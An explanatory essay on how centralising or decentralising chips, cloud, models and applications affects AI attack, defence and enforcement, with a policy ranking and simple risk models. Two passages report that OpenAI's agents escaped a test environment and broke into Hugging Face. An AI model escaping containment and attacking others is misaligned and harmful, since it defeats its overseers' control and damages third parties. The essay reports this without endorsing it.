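# Centralising or decentralising AI infrastructure: effects on attack, defence and enforcement at each layer

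## Centralisation, the layers of the AI stack, and the offence-defence balance

AI systems depend on a chain of suppliers that policy researchers call the AI stack. Some firms design and make specialised chips, others rent out computing power from data centres that house these chips, developers use that power to train models, and businesses build products on the models. When governments and companies impose an export licence, merge two firms, fund a public computing centre or release a model for free, they change how many independent actors control some part of the stack. Centralisation is a shift of control to fewer independent actors, and decentralisation is the reverse. In *Mapping AI Policy*, the legal researchers Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) describe the field as divided over which better limits the harm that AI does.

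The release of a model's weights illustrates the dispute. Weights are the numerical values that a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights and usually sell access through an online service, while developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download, inspect and modify. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) covers a joint paper in which Microsoft and Nvidia warn that organisations holding the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, so the provider can no longer enforce its safeguards on every user.

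Attackers benefit from that freedom. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* cites researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said that hackers had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries. Defenders benefit too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Philip Rathle, an executive at the software company Neo4j, says in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* that Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it had no access to sufficiently capable frontier ones. Rathle works for neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face, so his account is second-hand.

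Once a model's weights are published, a regulator can no longer have the model withdrawn. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in the world because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. Had Anthropic published the weights, it could not have withdrawn the models. Publication equips companies like Hugging Face, but nobody can recall the model afterwards. Keeping the weights private preserves the ability to withdraw a model, though doing so may cut off defenders along with everyone else, as it did in June.

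### Concentration of a market and centralisation of control

Concentration is the share of a market's capacity or sales that a few firms or states hold at a given time. Centralisation is a change in who decides. The two often occur together, but one can occur without the other.

*Mapping AI Policy* describes a proposal to require cloud providers to get government approval before allowing a training run capable of producing a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability). Suppose that twenty cloud companies of equal size compete to rent out computing power. Without the rule, a developer turned away by one company could try the other nineteen. Under the rule, the government's refusal would be final, so control over frontier training would be far more centralised even though the market would be just as competitive.

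If a single developer trained every leading model and published all the weights, production would be a monopoly, but anyone with enough hardware could use the models without asking. A holder of a capability is an actor who can use it without another actor's permission, so the number of holders can be very different from the number of producers.

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

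HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For two firms with shares of 90 and 10 percent, the index is 8,100 + 100 = 8,200. For five firms with 20 percent each, it is 5 × 400 = 2,000. Squaring gives larger firms more weight. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives 2,600 for four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, and a maximum of 10,000 for a single firm. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would have the same score, which is about 1.2 for the two-firm market and 5 for the five-firm market. The department's *Guideline 1*, part of the American merger guidelines, classes any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and treats a rise of more than 100 points as significant. By that standard, a market of five equal firms is highly concentrated, but one of six, at about 1,667, is not.

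The index is of limited use for AI policy because it measures market shares, which are only a rough guide to who can refuse whom. The twenty cloud firms, for example, score 20 × 25 = 500 both before and after the licence. The index also doesn't account for location. Five equal firms score 2,000 whether they are in five countries or all in one, where a single government can reach them all.

### Four layers and who acts at each

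Analysts divide the AI stack differently. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, count five layers: hardware, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and applications. *Mapping AI Policy* has seven stages because it also counts end users and the platforms that connect AI to the rest of the economy. Four layers are enough for questions of control: chips, cloud, models, and applications with the platforms around them. This grouping puts training data with the models, since developers collect or buy it, and end users at the end of the chain.

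**Chips.** Nvidia, AMD and Google design most AI chips. TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of advanced chips, using lithography machines that only ASML supplies, according to *Mapping AI Policy*. These chips provide compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models, which engineers measure in operations (FLOP) or number of chips. Governments act at this layer mainly through export controls. A chip can perform only so many operations, and one user's work displaces another's, so withholding chips deprives someone of compute in a way that withholding a copied file does not. Suppliers have less control after delivery because a buyer can run a chip without their permission, which is one reason researchers have proposed building monitoring mechanisms into the hardware.

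**Cloud.** Cloud providers keep the chips and rent out their use. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud held nearly three-quarters of the world market in about 2024, according to Gambacorta and Shreeti. Because providers bill by usage, they already measure how much computing each customer consumes. They can also cut a customer off at once, whereas an export restriction disrupts a business only after a delay. Cloud rules therefore resemble financial regulation, in which a bank can freeze an account.

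**Models.** Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek train models and set the terms on which others get them. Gambacorta and Shreeti put the number of foundation models, which other firms adapt to many uses, at over 300, but only a handful of firms produce them. The terms range from publishing the model's weights to restricted access, in which only vetted users can reach a model, or its most dangerous functions, through a service that the developer controls. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic has made Mythos Preview available only to selected organisations for defensive security work. They also report that Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight families, released its latest flagship without the weights.

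**Applications and platforms.** Deployers turn models into products such as hiring tools, coding assistants and chatbots. They know what their product is for, so they can forbid one use without restricting others. This layer also includes the marketplaces, gig-work sites and social networks through which an AI system's output reaches the physical world or a mass audience. Someone planning a chemical attack with a model's help still has to buy the ingredients, and a marketplace can refuse the sale without knowing which model gave the advice. This layer has many more firms than the others, although a single product can dominate a narrow market. ChatGPT had 60 percent of the chatbot market in 2024. That share alone adds 3,600 points to the index, twice the American threshold.

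One company can act at several layers. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and offers the Gemini application. Adding up the firms at each layer therefore overstates the number of independent actors in the stack.

### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance compares how hard it is to cause harm using a technology with how hard it is to prevent or limit that harm. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) traces the idea to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who proposed it in 1978 as a way to assess the likelihood of conflict. When offence has the advantage, a state can more easily destroy a rival's army and seize its land than defend its own, so waiting for the rival to move first is dangerous. When defence has the advantage, a state can make itself safe without threatening its neighbours. A military rule of thumb is that an invader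 needs about three times the defender's force. Many people believe that in cyberattacks the attacker has the easier job instead, but scholars have not reached a consensus.

Part of the difficulty is that writers use the balance to measure different things. Jervis was concerned with how likely an attack is, while others look at cost. In military terms, the question is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. For cyberattacks these sums are very uncertain, and Lohn points to estimates of the cost of offensive operations that differ by six orders of magnitude. A third measure is damage. Cyberattacks have caused substantial financial losses, but their military effects have been more muted. Their somewhat limited role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine lends some support to the view that they offer an attacker less than many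 had expected. The balance can also refer to coercion, as when a small state gains influence by threatening a richer one's many digital targets, or to inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords.

These measures can move in opposite directions. If AI made small intrusions easier and more common, while better backups reduced the damage from each one, the balance would shift towards offence when measured by frequency and towards defence when measured by damage. Lohn thinks a single definition is probably neither feasible nor desirable, and that it is more useful to ask which way AI shifts the current balance. Even that question has no general answer for cyberattacks. Lohn lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and expects AI to strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged.

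Both sides were states in Jervis's setting, but the attackers in Lohn's account also include criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders, and the defenders range from national governments to small organisations that cannot afford large security teams. Much defence also happens away from the target, as when a software company issues a patch that protects every customer who installs it. Restricting a capability to a few vetted holders could favour defence if those holders maintain the software that everybody uses. It could favour offence if the exposed targets are schools and hospitals outside the vetted group and the attackers have another source of the capability. Lohn therefore treats access as a separate condition from how capable AI becomes, and considers a range of cases, from controlled access to the free spread of models and agents.

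A government that wants to improve the offence-defence balance can restrict attackers' means or strengthen their targets. Curl and Rozenshtein, borrowing from the technologist Vitalik Buterin, call these options defanging the wolves and armouring the sheep. The first includes export controls and licences. The second includes investment in cybersecurity, early-warning systems, better ventilation against airborne disease and faster vaccine development. They argue that restriction is the only viable course for nuclear weapons because no adequate defence exists. For AI, they recommend strengthening defence where possible, because restriction is difficult, encourages workarounds and can degrade useful capabilities along with harmful ones.

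Restriction also tends to centralise, since keeping a capability from some people requires somebody with the power to refuse it. Anthropic, for example, acts as the single gatekeeper for Mythos Preview, withholding the model from attackers and giving it to chosen defenders. The link between restriction and centralisation is loose, though. Ding and Anderson report that the Chinese developer Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 only after carrying out security reviews and alerting organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems. A developer can also weaken a model's offensive abilities before release, as Tencent did with Hy4. This restricts attackers without requiring anyone to vet users later, but Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, cautions that no current method removes a model's risk completely.

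### Curl and Rozenshtein's framework

US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and Curl and Rozenshtein wrote their paper to help people tell such bills apart. They sort interventions by the harm addressed, the stage of the AI stack targeted, and seven design factors. One factor is the effect on concentration of power. The others are whether to prevent harm or respond to it, whether to restrict offence or strengthen defence, how blunt a rule is, how feasible enforcement is, who can avoid the harm most cheaply, and whether regulation is the right tool.

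They claim that any intervention falls somewhere on a spectrum from promoting centralisation to promoting decentralisation, but that its position alone does not determine its effects, because concentration at each layer interacts with the offence-defence balance and with enforcement.

The same degree of concentration brings different benefits and harms at different layers. A concentrated chip supply chain gives governments a control point, a place where a few actors can block, monitor or withdraw access for many others. It also exposes users to common failure, in which one fault or attack disables many of them because they depend on the same component. At the application layer, having more firms allows products that suit many particular settings but makes enforcement harder. Rules are also less targeted nearer the chip end of the stack. A limit on advanced chips constrains medical research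 as much as weapons development, while a deployer can prohibit a single use.

Curl and Rozenshtein give arguments for having many AI developers and for having few. With many, one may catch a problem that another missed, and an error by any one of them is likely to do less damage than an error by a dominant firm. Competition may also push each to cut corners on safety, though, and a regulator has more companies to watch. A few developers are easier to supervise, but Curl and Rozenshtein cite the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that concentrated industries acquire outsized lobbying power and capture their regulators.

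The remaining condition is enforceability, meaning whether an authority can detect breaches of a rule, attribute them to someone within legal reach, and stop or punish them. Ordinary law needs an identifiable defendant inside the jurisdiction. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that control over chips and cloud computing becomes more valuable if the wrongdoer is foreign or anonymous, because it works even when nobody can reach the end user. They also ask whether compliance is observable, who will enforce the rule, and whether the penalties deter. In their example of the tension, encouraging open-weight models could ease worries about concentrated power but make it harder to limit malicious actors and enforce rules.

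Curl and Rozenshtein name these interactions but do not rank policies from most to least centralising, or model how the layer, the balance and enforcement combine. They acknowledge in the conclusion of *Mapping AI Policy* that they leave the trade-offs unresolved, because so much depends on context, values and the specific harm. To decide whether to adopt the licence for frontier training runs, a legislator who accepted the whole framework would still have to estimate how many attackers the licence would stop and how many defenders it would deprive, and then judge how many developers would move to a cloud provider in another country.

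## Ranking policies from centralising to decentralising

That legislator would need to know how much control a training licence moves, and to whom, before estimating how many attackers and defenders it would affect. Curl and Rozenshtein give no method in *Mapping AI Policy* for placing a policy on their spectrum, but answering four questions separately for chips, cloud, models and applications can provide one.

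### Four questions for each layer

**How does the number of independent holders change?** The count excludes customers whose provider can cut them off. Two subsidiaries of one company count as one holder, because the parent decides for both.

**Who gains the power to refuse?** A policy can shift this power without changing the size of any firm, as in the example of the twenty cloud companies. Some rules remove it, such as a law that forbids a dominant provider to turn away its competitors.

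**Does the policy raise the fixed cost of entry?** A fixed cost, such as the price of a compulsory test, is the same whatever a firm's size. Fixed costs are hardest on new and small firms, so they can reduce the number of holders later even if no firm is refused entry.

**Can anyone reverse it?** Repealing a law may not undo its effects. A legislature can repeal an audit duty in one vote, but nobody can recall published model weights. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, mainly aims to preserve future choices. It recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate later, through reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, pre-deployment testing and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost, so the programme would barely affect market entry. It would still move some control to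 the state, which would know more about frontier systems and hold powers it could use later.

The training licence affects each layer differently. The number of chip designers, chip manufacturers and cloud providers stays the same, but no cloud provider can accept a frontier training run on its own authority. Developers who could once train at the frontier by renting enough computing power now need permission, and must pay to apply for it. Application firms need no licence, though they may have fewer models to choose from. Repeal would be simple, but a developer that abandoned frontier work while the law was in force might not return to it.

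If one policy centralises at least as much as another on every question at every layer, and more on at least one, it ranks as more centralising however a reader weighs the questions. By this test, a state-run project that replaces all private frontier developers ranks above a licence. For most pairs the answers conflict, so the ranking below gives most weight to the number of holders and the power to refuse, because centralisation is defined by who controls what. Entry costs come next because they affect control by eventually reducing the number of holders. Reversibility decides the order of policies that are otherwise close.

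### The ranking

The ranking is an editorial judgement, not a measurement. It assumes that one large country adopts each policy without exemptions, and it covers the first few years after adoption.

| Place | Policy and main layer | Power to refuse | Fixed cost of entry | Reversal | Reason for the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single state-run project, with private frontier training banned (models) | The state gains it over all frontier work | No private entry | Hard, because rival teams have dissolved | One holder replaces several |
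| 2 | Licences for frontier training (cloud and models) | A regulator gains it | High | Simple to repeal, but deterred firms may not return | Several developers remain, each by permission |
| 3 | Export controls on chips (chips) | The exporting government gains it over foreign buyers | High abroad, little change at home | Quick to lift, but foreign substitutes remain | The veto can cover whole countries but spares domestic buyers |
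| 4 | Identity checks on cloud customers (cloud) | Providers and the government gain it over some customers | Modest | Easy | Most customers pass, so the veto is narrow |
| 5 | Audit duties (models) | Auditors gain some influence | High for small developers | Easy | Nobody has a formal veto, but the cost can remove small developers |
| 6 | Disclosure duties (models) | Nobody gains it | Low | Easy, though published information stays public | A small cost and slightly more state oversight |
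| 7 | Liability for harm (models and applications) | Nobody gains it before release | Low at first, rising with the harm done | Easy | Courts act after the event, and only against those who cause harm |
| 8 | Non-discrimination rules (cloud and platforms) | Dominant providers lose it | Low | Easy | Ownership stays the same, but rivals can get in |
| 9 | Public computing (cloud) | The state gains it over its own machines only | Falls | Ends when the funding ends | Users gain another supplier |
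| 10 | Open-weight release (models) | The developer gives it up | Falls sharply for users | Impossible for released weights | Everyone who downloads and can run the model becomes a holder |
| 11 | Support for distributed training (cloud and models) | Cloud providers and states lose it, if the method works | Falls | Funding can stop, but published methods remain | Production spreads as well as use |

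Policymakers have little experience with the policies at the top of the ranking. Curl and Rozenshtein class training licences as speculative, and chip export controls and cloud identity checks as in flux. Winter and Bullock cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal for a state-run project, in which the US government would eventually prohibit private companies from working on transformative AI (systems that would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did) and run its own programme. This policy ranks first because of the ban. A state laboratory that competed with private ones would add a holder, so it would rank near public computing.

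The order from audits to liability is the least certain part of the table. A small company cannot lose more than it owns, so liability may burden it less than a compulsory bill would, even though large damages might seem to favour richer firms. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that liability deters less when the defendant cannot pay, and they discuss compulsory insurance as a remedy. If insurers could keep a developer out of the market by declining to cover it, liability would move up the table, close to licensing.

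Non-discrimination rules require a provider to serve all customers, including competitors, on equal terms. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) recall the American dispute over such rules for internet service providers. Supporters wanted to protect users and free expression, while critics warned that the rules would hinder broadband innovation. If the critics' warning also applied to AI clouds, equal terms would spread access to computing power but slow its improvement.

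Open-weight release comes before distributed training because the developer still decides whether to release the next model. In distributed training, many owners in different places pool their machines to train a model, so no single data centre is essential. Hu (2025), in *Is Decentralized Artificial Intelligence Governable?*, describes related projects that use blockchains, ledgers shared among many computers, to spread data, computation and coordination. Hu considers these projects resistant to ordinary regulation because their networks cross borders. Distributed training's last place in the table depends on that resistance and on its becoming good enough to compete with training in a large data centre.

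### Public computing and compliance costs

Public computing can decentralise access to computing power, although a ranking based on ownership would put it near the centralising end because the state owns more machines. Suppose that three companies rent out nearly all the computing power in a country, and the government builds a centre for universities and small firms. A university that all three companies have priced out can now apply to the centre, and it is shut out completely only if the government also turns it away. If the government had bought the three companies instead, state ownership would have grown much more, and the government could shut the university out on its own.

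Data can follow the same pattern. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the Trump administration's Genesis Mission as an attempt to combine federal scientific archives on one platform, so that academics and small companies without their own datasets can develop AI. The archive becomes more centralised as access to it widens. In both cases, the key factor is who allocates the resource. The state has limited power to refuse if reviewers award computing time by published criteria. But if a minister approves each project, public computing starts to resemble a licence for anyone who cannot afford private computing.

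Audit duties mislead in the opposite direction. The legislature names no winner, and every developer faces the same rule. Suppose, for illustration, that an audit costs $2 million whatever the developer's size. As a share of revenue, the burden is:

burden = audit cost ÷ annual revenue

A $2 million audit costs a developer with $500 million in revenue 0.4 percent of that revenue, and a developer with $10 million in revenue 20 percent. If both have a profit margin of 15 percent before the audit, the larger firm's profit falls from $75 million to $73 million, while the smaller firm's profit of $1.5 million becomes a loss of $0.5 million.

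A market with one $500 million developer and ten $10 million developers has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 6,970. If one small developer closes and its customers move to the large one, the index rises to 7,250 without a merger. That increase of about 280 points is nearly three times the rise that American merger guidelines treat as significant.

Curl and Rozenshtein list cost and market concentration as the main limitation of third-party audits, and say that large companies can more easily afford extensive testing. They don't say how much an audit costs, so the size of the effect is unknown. They raise the same concern about rules for data suppliers.

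An exemption for small firms removes much of the effect. If developers with revenue below $50 million need no audit, the ten small firms pay nothing. The exemption creates a smaller problem at the threshold, because a firm that grows from $49 million to $51 million then owes 3.9 percent of its revenue, which gives it a reason to stay small. Charging every firm 0.4 percent of revenue would avoid the jump, but the $10 million firm would pay only $40,000 and someone else would have to cover the remaining $1.96 million. An audit duty with a generous exemption belongs next to disclosure in the table, while one without any exemption could affect small developers as much as a licence.

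The number of rule-makers also affects these costs. Zhang (2025), in *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom*, defends the American system in which many states make their own AI rules, because it allows local experiments and makes regulation more resilient. She concedes in the article, as reprinted in the Dhaka Courier, that this system raises compliance costs, especially for smaller companies. Dividing authority among fifty legislatures can therefore help to concentrate the market they regulate. Zhang answers that instead of following fifty sets of rules, companies settle on the strictest workable standard, often California's, as they did for car emissions and data privacy. That reduces the cost, but one state then in effect decides for the others, so rule-making becomes less decentralised than it appears.

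### Intended and actual effects over time

As the audit example shows, a legislature that wants safer models may also get fewer developers. This gap between purpose and effect can widen or reverse over time. Governments adopt chip export controls to keep advanced computing from rivals, and in the first years fewer foreign actors can train large models. Curl and Rozenshtein report the argument that these controls have since encouraged China to invest in its own semiconductor industry and led firms such as DeepSeek to find methods that need less computing power. Others think that fears of such substitution are overblown. If the argument is right, export controls, which rank third for centralisation at the start, will eventually produce a second chip industry outside the control of the government that imposed them.

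Identity checks in the cloud could turn out similarly. Providers would tell the government when foreign customers used more than a set amount of computing power. Some developers might respond by moving to providers in less regulated countries, and some governments might build their own clouds to escape American oversight. There would then be more independent providers, and the original checks would cover a shrinking share of them. Curl and Rozenshtein warn more generally that where new firms can easily enter a market, a rule that binds only established firms may send business to less scrupulous ones.

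Decentralising policies can also end up centralising the market. A developer that gives away a strong model makes it harder for rivals to charge for theirs. If those rivals go out of business and the developer stops publishing weights, users keep an ageing model and depend on one company for anything better. No source establishes that this has happened across the market, but Alibaba's decision to release its latest flagship without weights shows that an open developer can change course. Each policy's rank therefore needs a stated period. Export controls are strongly centralising over three years, but their rank over fifteen years depends on whether foreign substitutes succeed.

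### Whether one axis is enough

The ranking reduces several kinds of control to a single order, and research on how states govern AI suggests that this loses information. In *Destined for Balance?*, Sun and Chen (2025) compared eight countries on three dimensions: how much power the central government holds, how far local governments and non-state actors take part, and how open AI systems are to inspection. They counted national and local AI policies, open models and datasets, and developer communities, and added an existing index of non-state participation. From these they calculated a score between 0 and 1, with 1 the most decentralised.

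Sun and Chen rank China as the most decentralised at 0.97, followed by the United States at 0.88 and Germany at 0.69. Russia is the most centralised at 0.02. Zhang describes China in almost the opposite way, as a centralised, top-down system that contrasts with American federalism. They disagree largely because Zhang looks at judicial review and the several levels of American government, while Sun and Chen credit China for its open models and its many provincial policies, such as Shanghai's AI regulation of 2022. A country could score well on those counts even if its central government kept the power to overrule everyone.

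Two countries with the same score can also differ a good deal. Singapore and India both score 0.18, but Sun and Chen class Singapore as high on both institutional control and coordination of innovation, and India as high on control but low on coordination.

Sun and Chen find that rich states with strong AI research tend to decentralise, but some of this relationship may come from the measures themselves. They judge research partly by the number of AI systems a country has developed and decentralisation partly by its number of open models, and a country that builds many systems has more to publish. Their sample is also small, and when they applied a stricter test, wealth and research were sufficient for decentralisation only in combination with a high level of ethical risk. Their scores are better evidence that centralisation has several dimensions than of where any particular country belongs.

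Other writers divide control differently. In the *Harvard National Security Journal*, Wu (2025) uses the term "techno-federalism" for the interplay of central, local and market power in the competition between the United States and China. Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors distinguish four actors (the people, the state, enterprises and AI itself) and five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (control of data and information systems), narrative (influence over how people interpret facts), authoritative (command that people accept as legitimate) and physical. Under this scheme, identity checks in the cloud give the state more information and authority but leave economic power with the providers. Public computing gives the state economic power and may give university researchers more epistemic power.

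Treating AI as an actor is the most debatable part of the scheme. The three authors mean that AI systems now sort job applicants, decide loans and direct public attention with little human involvement. They do not claim that these systems are conscious or are persons. Here, a system that its developer can switch off is not a holder, because it works with the developer's permission. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were an exception while nobody stopped them.

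Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also argue that a policy's place on the spectrum should be able to change. They propose a federated system, modelled on James Madison's design for the American constitution, that moves functions between central and distributed governance as conditions change. The centre would temporarily take on more authority when AI capabilities advance quickly and create risks for the whole system, and authority would move back out when rules become rigid and block useful experiments. Monitoring would trigger these moves, using measures such as market concentration or evidence that one actor can no longer check another. Emergency powers would end automatically on a set date.

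Such a design depends heavily on reversibility. A licence with a sunset clause can fit into it, but published weights cannot be brought back under central control, and a research team that dispersed when the state took over its field cannot be reassembled. The proposal lists possible triggers but leaves open the hardest decision, which is what level of concentration should set them off. A government that has gained temporary powers has an interest in finding that the emergency continues. The proposal acknowledges this danger and suggests independent boards that could revoke authorisations. It also states that its mechanisms presuppose a liberal democracy.

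The objection therefore holds against giving a whole country a single score. It is weaker against comparing policies only by who can stop others from using a capability. When the four answers for a policy agree, its place in the table is a fair summary. The answers conflict for public computing and audits, so the separate answers are a better guide to those policies.

### Leicht's account of a shift towards decentralisation

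Some observers think the whole field is moving along the spectrum. Leicht, in *The New AI Policy Frontier*, writes that AI policy long aimed for a small number of powerful systems, built by a few developers under government oversight and aligned with society's preferences. In his view, this programme largely failed. It conflicted with companies' interest in releasing products quickly, governments' interest in competing with other countries, and customers' dislike of chatbots that refuse instructions. It also offered little on unemployment or inequality.

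Leicht sees a new group of proposals that try to spread control instead. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine want AI that strengthens human workers rather than replacing them. Saffron Huang and Sam Manning propose measures to prepare for AI's economic effects. Séb Krier, Justin Bullock and Sam Hammond consider how institutions could preserve democratic influence. Leicht admits that the grouping is imperfect and that some of these writers might object to it.

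*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, partly supports Leicht's description of the older programme. It lists concrete proposals such as pauses in development, licensing and controls on AI inputs, all of which concentrate the power to refuse. It also lists safety practices within laboratories and the use of existing laws, which need not concentrate that power. Decentralising ideas are older than Leicht's account suggests. Buterin published his case for defensive technology in November 2023, and Winter and Bullock describe it as a way of avoiding a closed, centralised future.

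Leicht's essay is undated, but he refers to OpenAI's recent withdrawal of an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please, which puts the essay in about 2025. Proposals published since then fit his account fairly well. Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors set out their federated design in February 2026, and a month later Curl and Rozenshtein recommended strengthening defences rather than restricting capabilities wherever possible.

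Decisions by governments and companies in 2026 mostly moved towards centralising instead. The American export order in June led Anthropic to cut off every customer's access to two models, and the company limited Mythos Preview to organisations it had chosen. Exceptions include Z.AI's publication of GLM-5.3. A few prominent cases cannot establish a trend, but they suggest that the shift towards decentralising has happened more among people who write proposals than among those who control access.

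Leicht anticipated this difficulty. He warned that policymakers would resist giving up a means of control, especially one they could not recover, and that security officials would resist most. He advised supporters of decentralisation to separate the economic uses of AI from its military and intelligence uses. But he doubted that the technology would allow this, because AI's ability to automate work and speed up research is valuable for both. The June order applied to whole models, so customers with ordinary commercial uses lost access too.

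## How the number of holders affects attack and defence

A policy's place in the ranking depends mainly on how many holders it leaves and who can refuse whom. The ranking does not show whether fewer holders means less harm, because each new holder may be an attacker, a defender or both. A simple model helps to separate these effects.

### A model with equal holders

Suppose that each of n holders has the same probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, and that no holder influences another. A single holder avoids disaster with probability 1 − p, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore:

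P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 percent, P in one year is 3.0 percent for three holders and 26 percent for thirty. Adding years raises the risk in the same way as adding holders. Three holders over ten years face the same 26 percent risk as thirty holders over one year, because both cases involve thirty chances of disaster. Over ten years, thirty holders face a 95 percent risk.

This version has no defenders in it. To add them, let p be the probability that a holder attempts an attack during the year, and s the share of attempts that succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is:

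E = n × p × s

Three holders with p at 1 percent and s at 50 percent would produce 0.015 successful attacks a year, or about one every 67 years. Thirty such holders would produce one about every seven years. Having ten times as many holders therefore reduces harm only if it cuts s to less than a tenth of its earlier value, here below 5 percent. Some of the new holders will be defenders, so s may well fall. Advocates of open models and advocates of restriction disagree mainly about how far it would fall.

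### When holders differ

In practice, some holders are more dangerous than others. Thirty careful holders with a p of 0.1 percent each create a yearly risk of 3.0 percent, the same as three holders at 1 percent. Adding one group with a p of 20 percent raises the total to 22 percent. Removing half of the careful holders would then lower it only to 21 percent. Identity checks on cloud customers could therefore cut the risk a great deal while turning away very few people, provided they caught the dangerous ones.

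A new capability would affect some kinds of attacker more than others. According to Lohn, terrorist groups may have money and want to destroy, but they have historically had little technical skill. A model that supplied that skill would raise p more for them than for a state that already employs large teams of hackers.

Holders also influence one another. If all thirty relied on the same faulty system and it failed everywhere at once, the yearly chance of any disaster would be 1 percent instead of 26 percent, but thirty disasters would happen together. The expected number of disasters is 0.3 a year in both cases. Competition can also raise p if holders skip safety tests to keep up with each other.

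The model so far treats all successful attacks as equally harmful, but the damage they do varies widely. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts the damage from one piece of malware, NotPetya, at over $10 billion, whereas a typical attack by political activists defaces a website. Including the average loss from a successful attack, L, accounts for this difference and makes expected harm n × p × s × L. A sole holder that turned its power on everyone else might have a low p but a very large L.

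Finally, s depends on how attackers choose their targets. Suppose 950 of a country's 1,000 hospitals have repaired a flaw. An attacker who picks hospitals at random succeeds 5 percent of the time, but one who can scan for the flaw can attack only the other 50 and succeed almost every time. When attackers can scan, partial protection therefore reduces the number of possible victims much more than it reduces s.

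### When both sides invest more

Spreading a capability usually strengthens both attackers and defenders. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides increase their efforts in proportion. It compares the problem to building a wall along a border. An attacker can walk round a wall that covers half the border, so doubling the wall's length makes it far more than twice as useful.

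Their main digital example concerns zero days, which are software flaws that the software's makers and users do not know about. Both sides search a program that contains N flaws. The attacker's effort is enough to find A of them and the defender's to find D, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. If the two search independently, a flaw in the attacker's hands has a probability of (N − D)/N of being one the defender missed. The expected number of zero days is therefore:

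Z = A × (N − D)/N

The formula holds until one side has found every flaw. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, it gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero days for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. Beyond the halfway point, the defender has closed so many flaws that further effort by both sides leaves the attacker with fewer usable ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in ground invasions, where a defender with enough troops can hold the whole front.

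They identify four conditions that together produce the pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point of attack can stop the attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, gaps remain that the attacker can use.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at one.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose an attacker fires ten missiles and the defender fires ten interceptors, each with a 50 percent chance of stopping its target, and every missile that gets through hits. On average, five missiles hit. If each side fires a hundred, fifty hit. A ship could avoid this only by surrounding itself with a wall of interceptors, which would get in each other's way. More investment by both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker.

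The software model has one attacker, but it extends easily to several. Suppose that one attacker finds two of the ten flaws and the defender finds five. The attacker can expect to hold one zero day. Now suppose that a better search tool spreads, so that ten attackers each find two flaws and the defender finds nine. The ten attackers can expect to hold 0.9 different zero days between them, slightly fewer than the single attacker held before. But several attackers may hold the same zero day, so if each uses every one it has, the expected number of attacks doubles from one to two. The better tool cuts s fivefold, from 50 percent to 10 percent, but this doesn't offset the tenfold rise in attackers.

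The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, but in practice automated tools may lead both to the same flaws, which would favour the defender. That is a reason to let defenders use the tools that attackers already have. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win in the long run only if defenders find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

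Withers doubts that this point is near. He argues that complex software built with current methods contains a practically inexhaustible number of flaws, so better tools will keep finding more. If N is very large, both sides stay in the upper rows of the table. With 10,000 flaws, if each side finds 1,000 instead of 100, the attacker's zero days rise from 99 to 900.

He adds an economic argument. Older security tools cost almost nothing to run, so a defender could use them everywhere, but the most capable AI systems need a lot of computing power each time they run. Suppose a thorough search costs $1,000 per system. A company with 10,000 systems would pay $10 million to search them all, while an attacker could search fifty for $50,000 and would need to find only one flaw. According to Withers, prices for a given level of AI capability have fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. At that rate,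 a year later the company could search everything for $1 million, but by then the attacker might have a better model.

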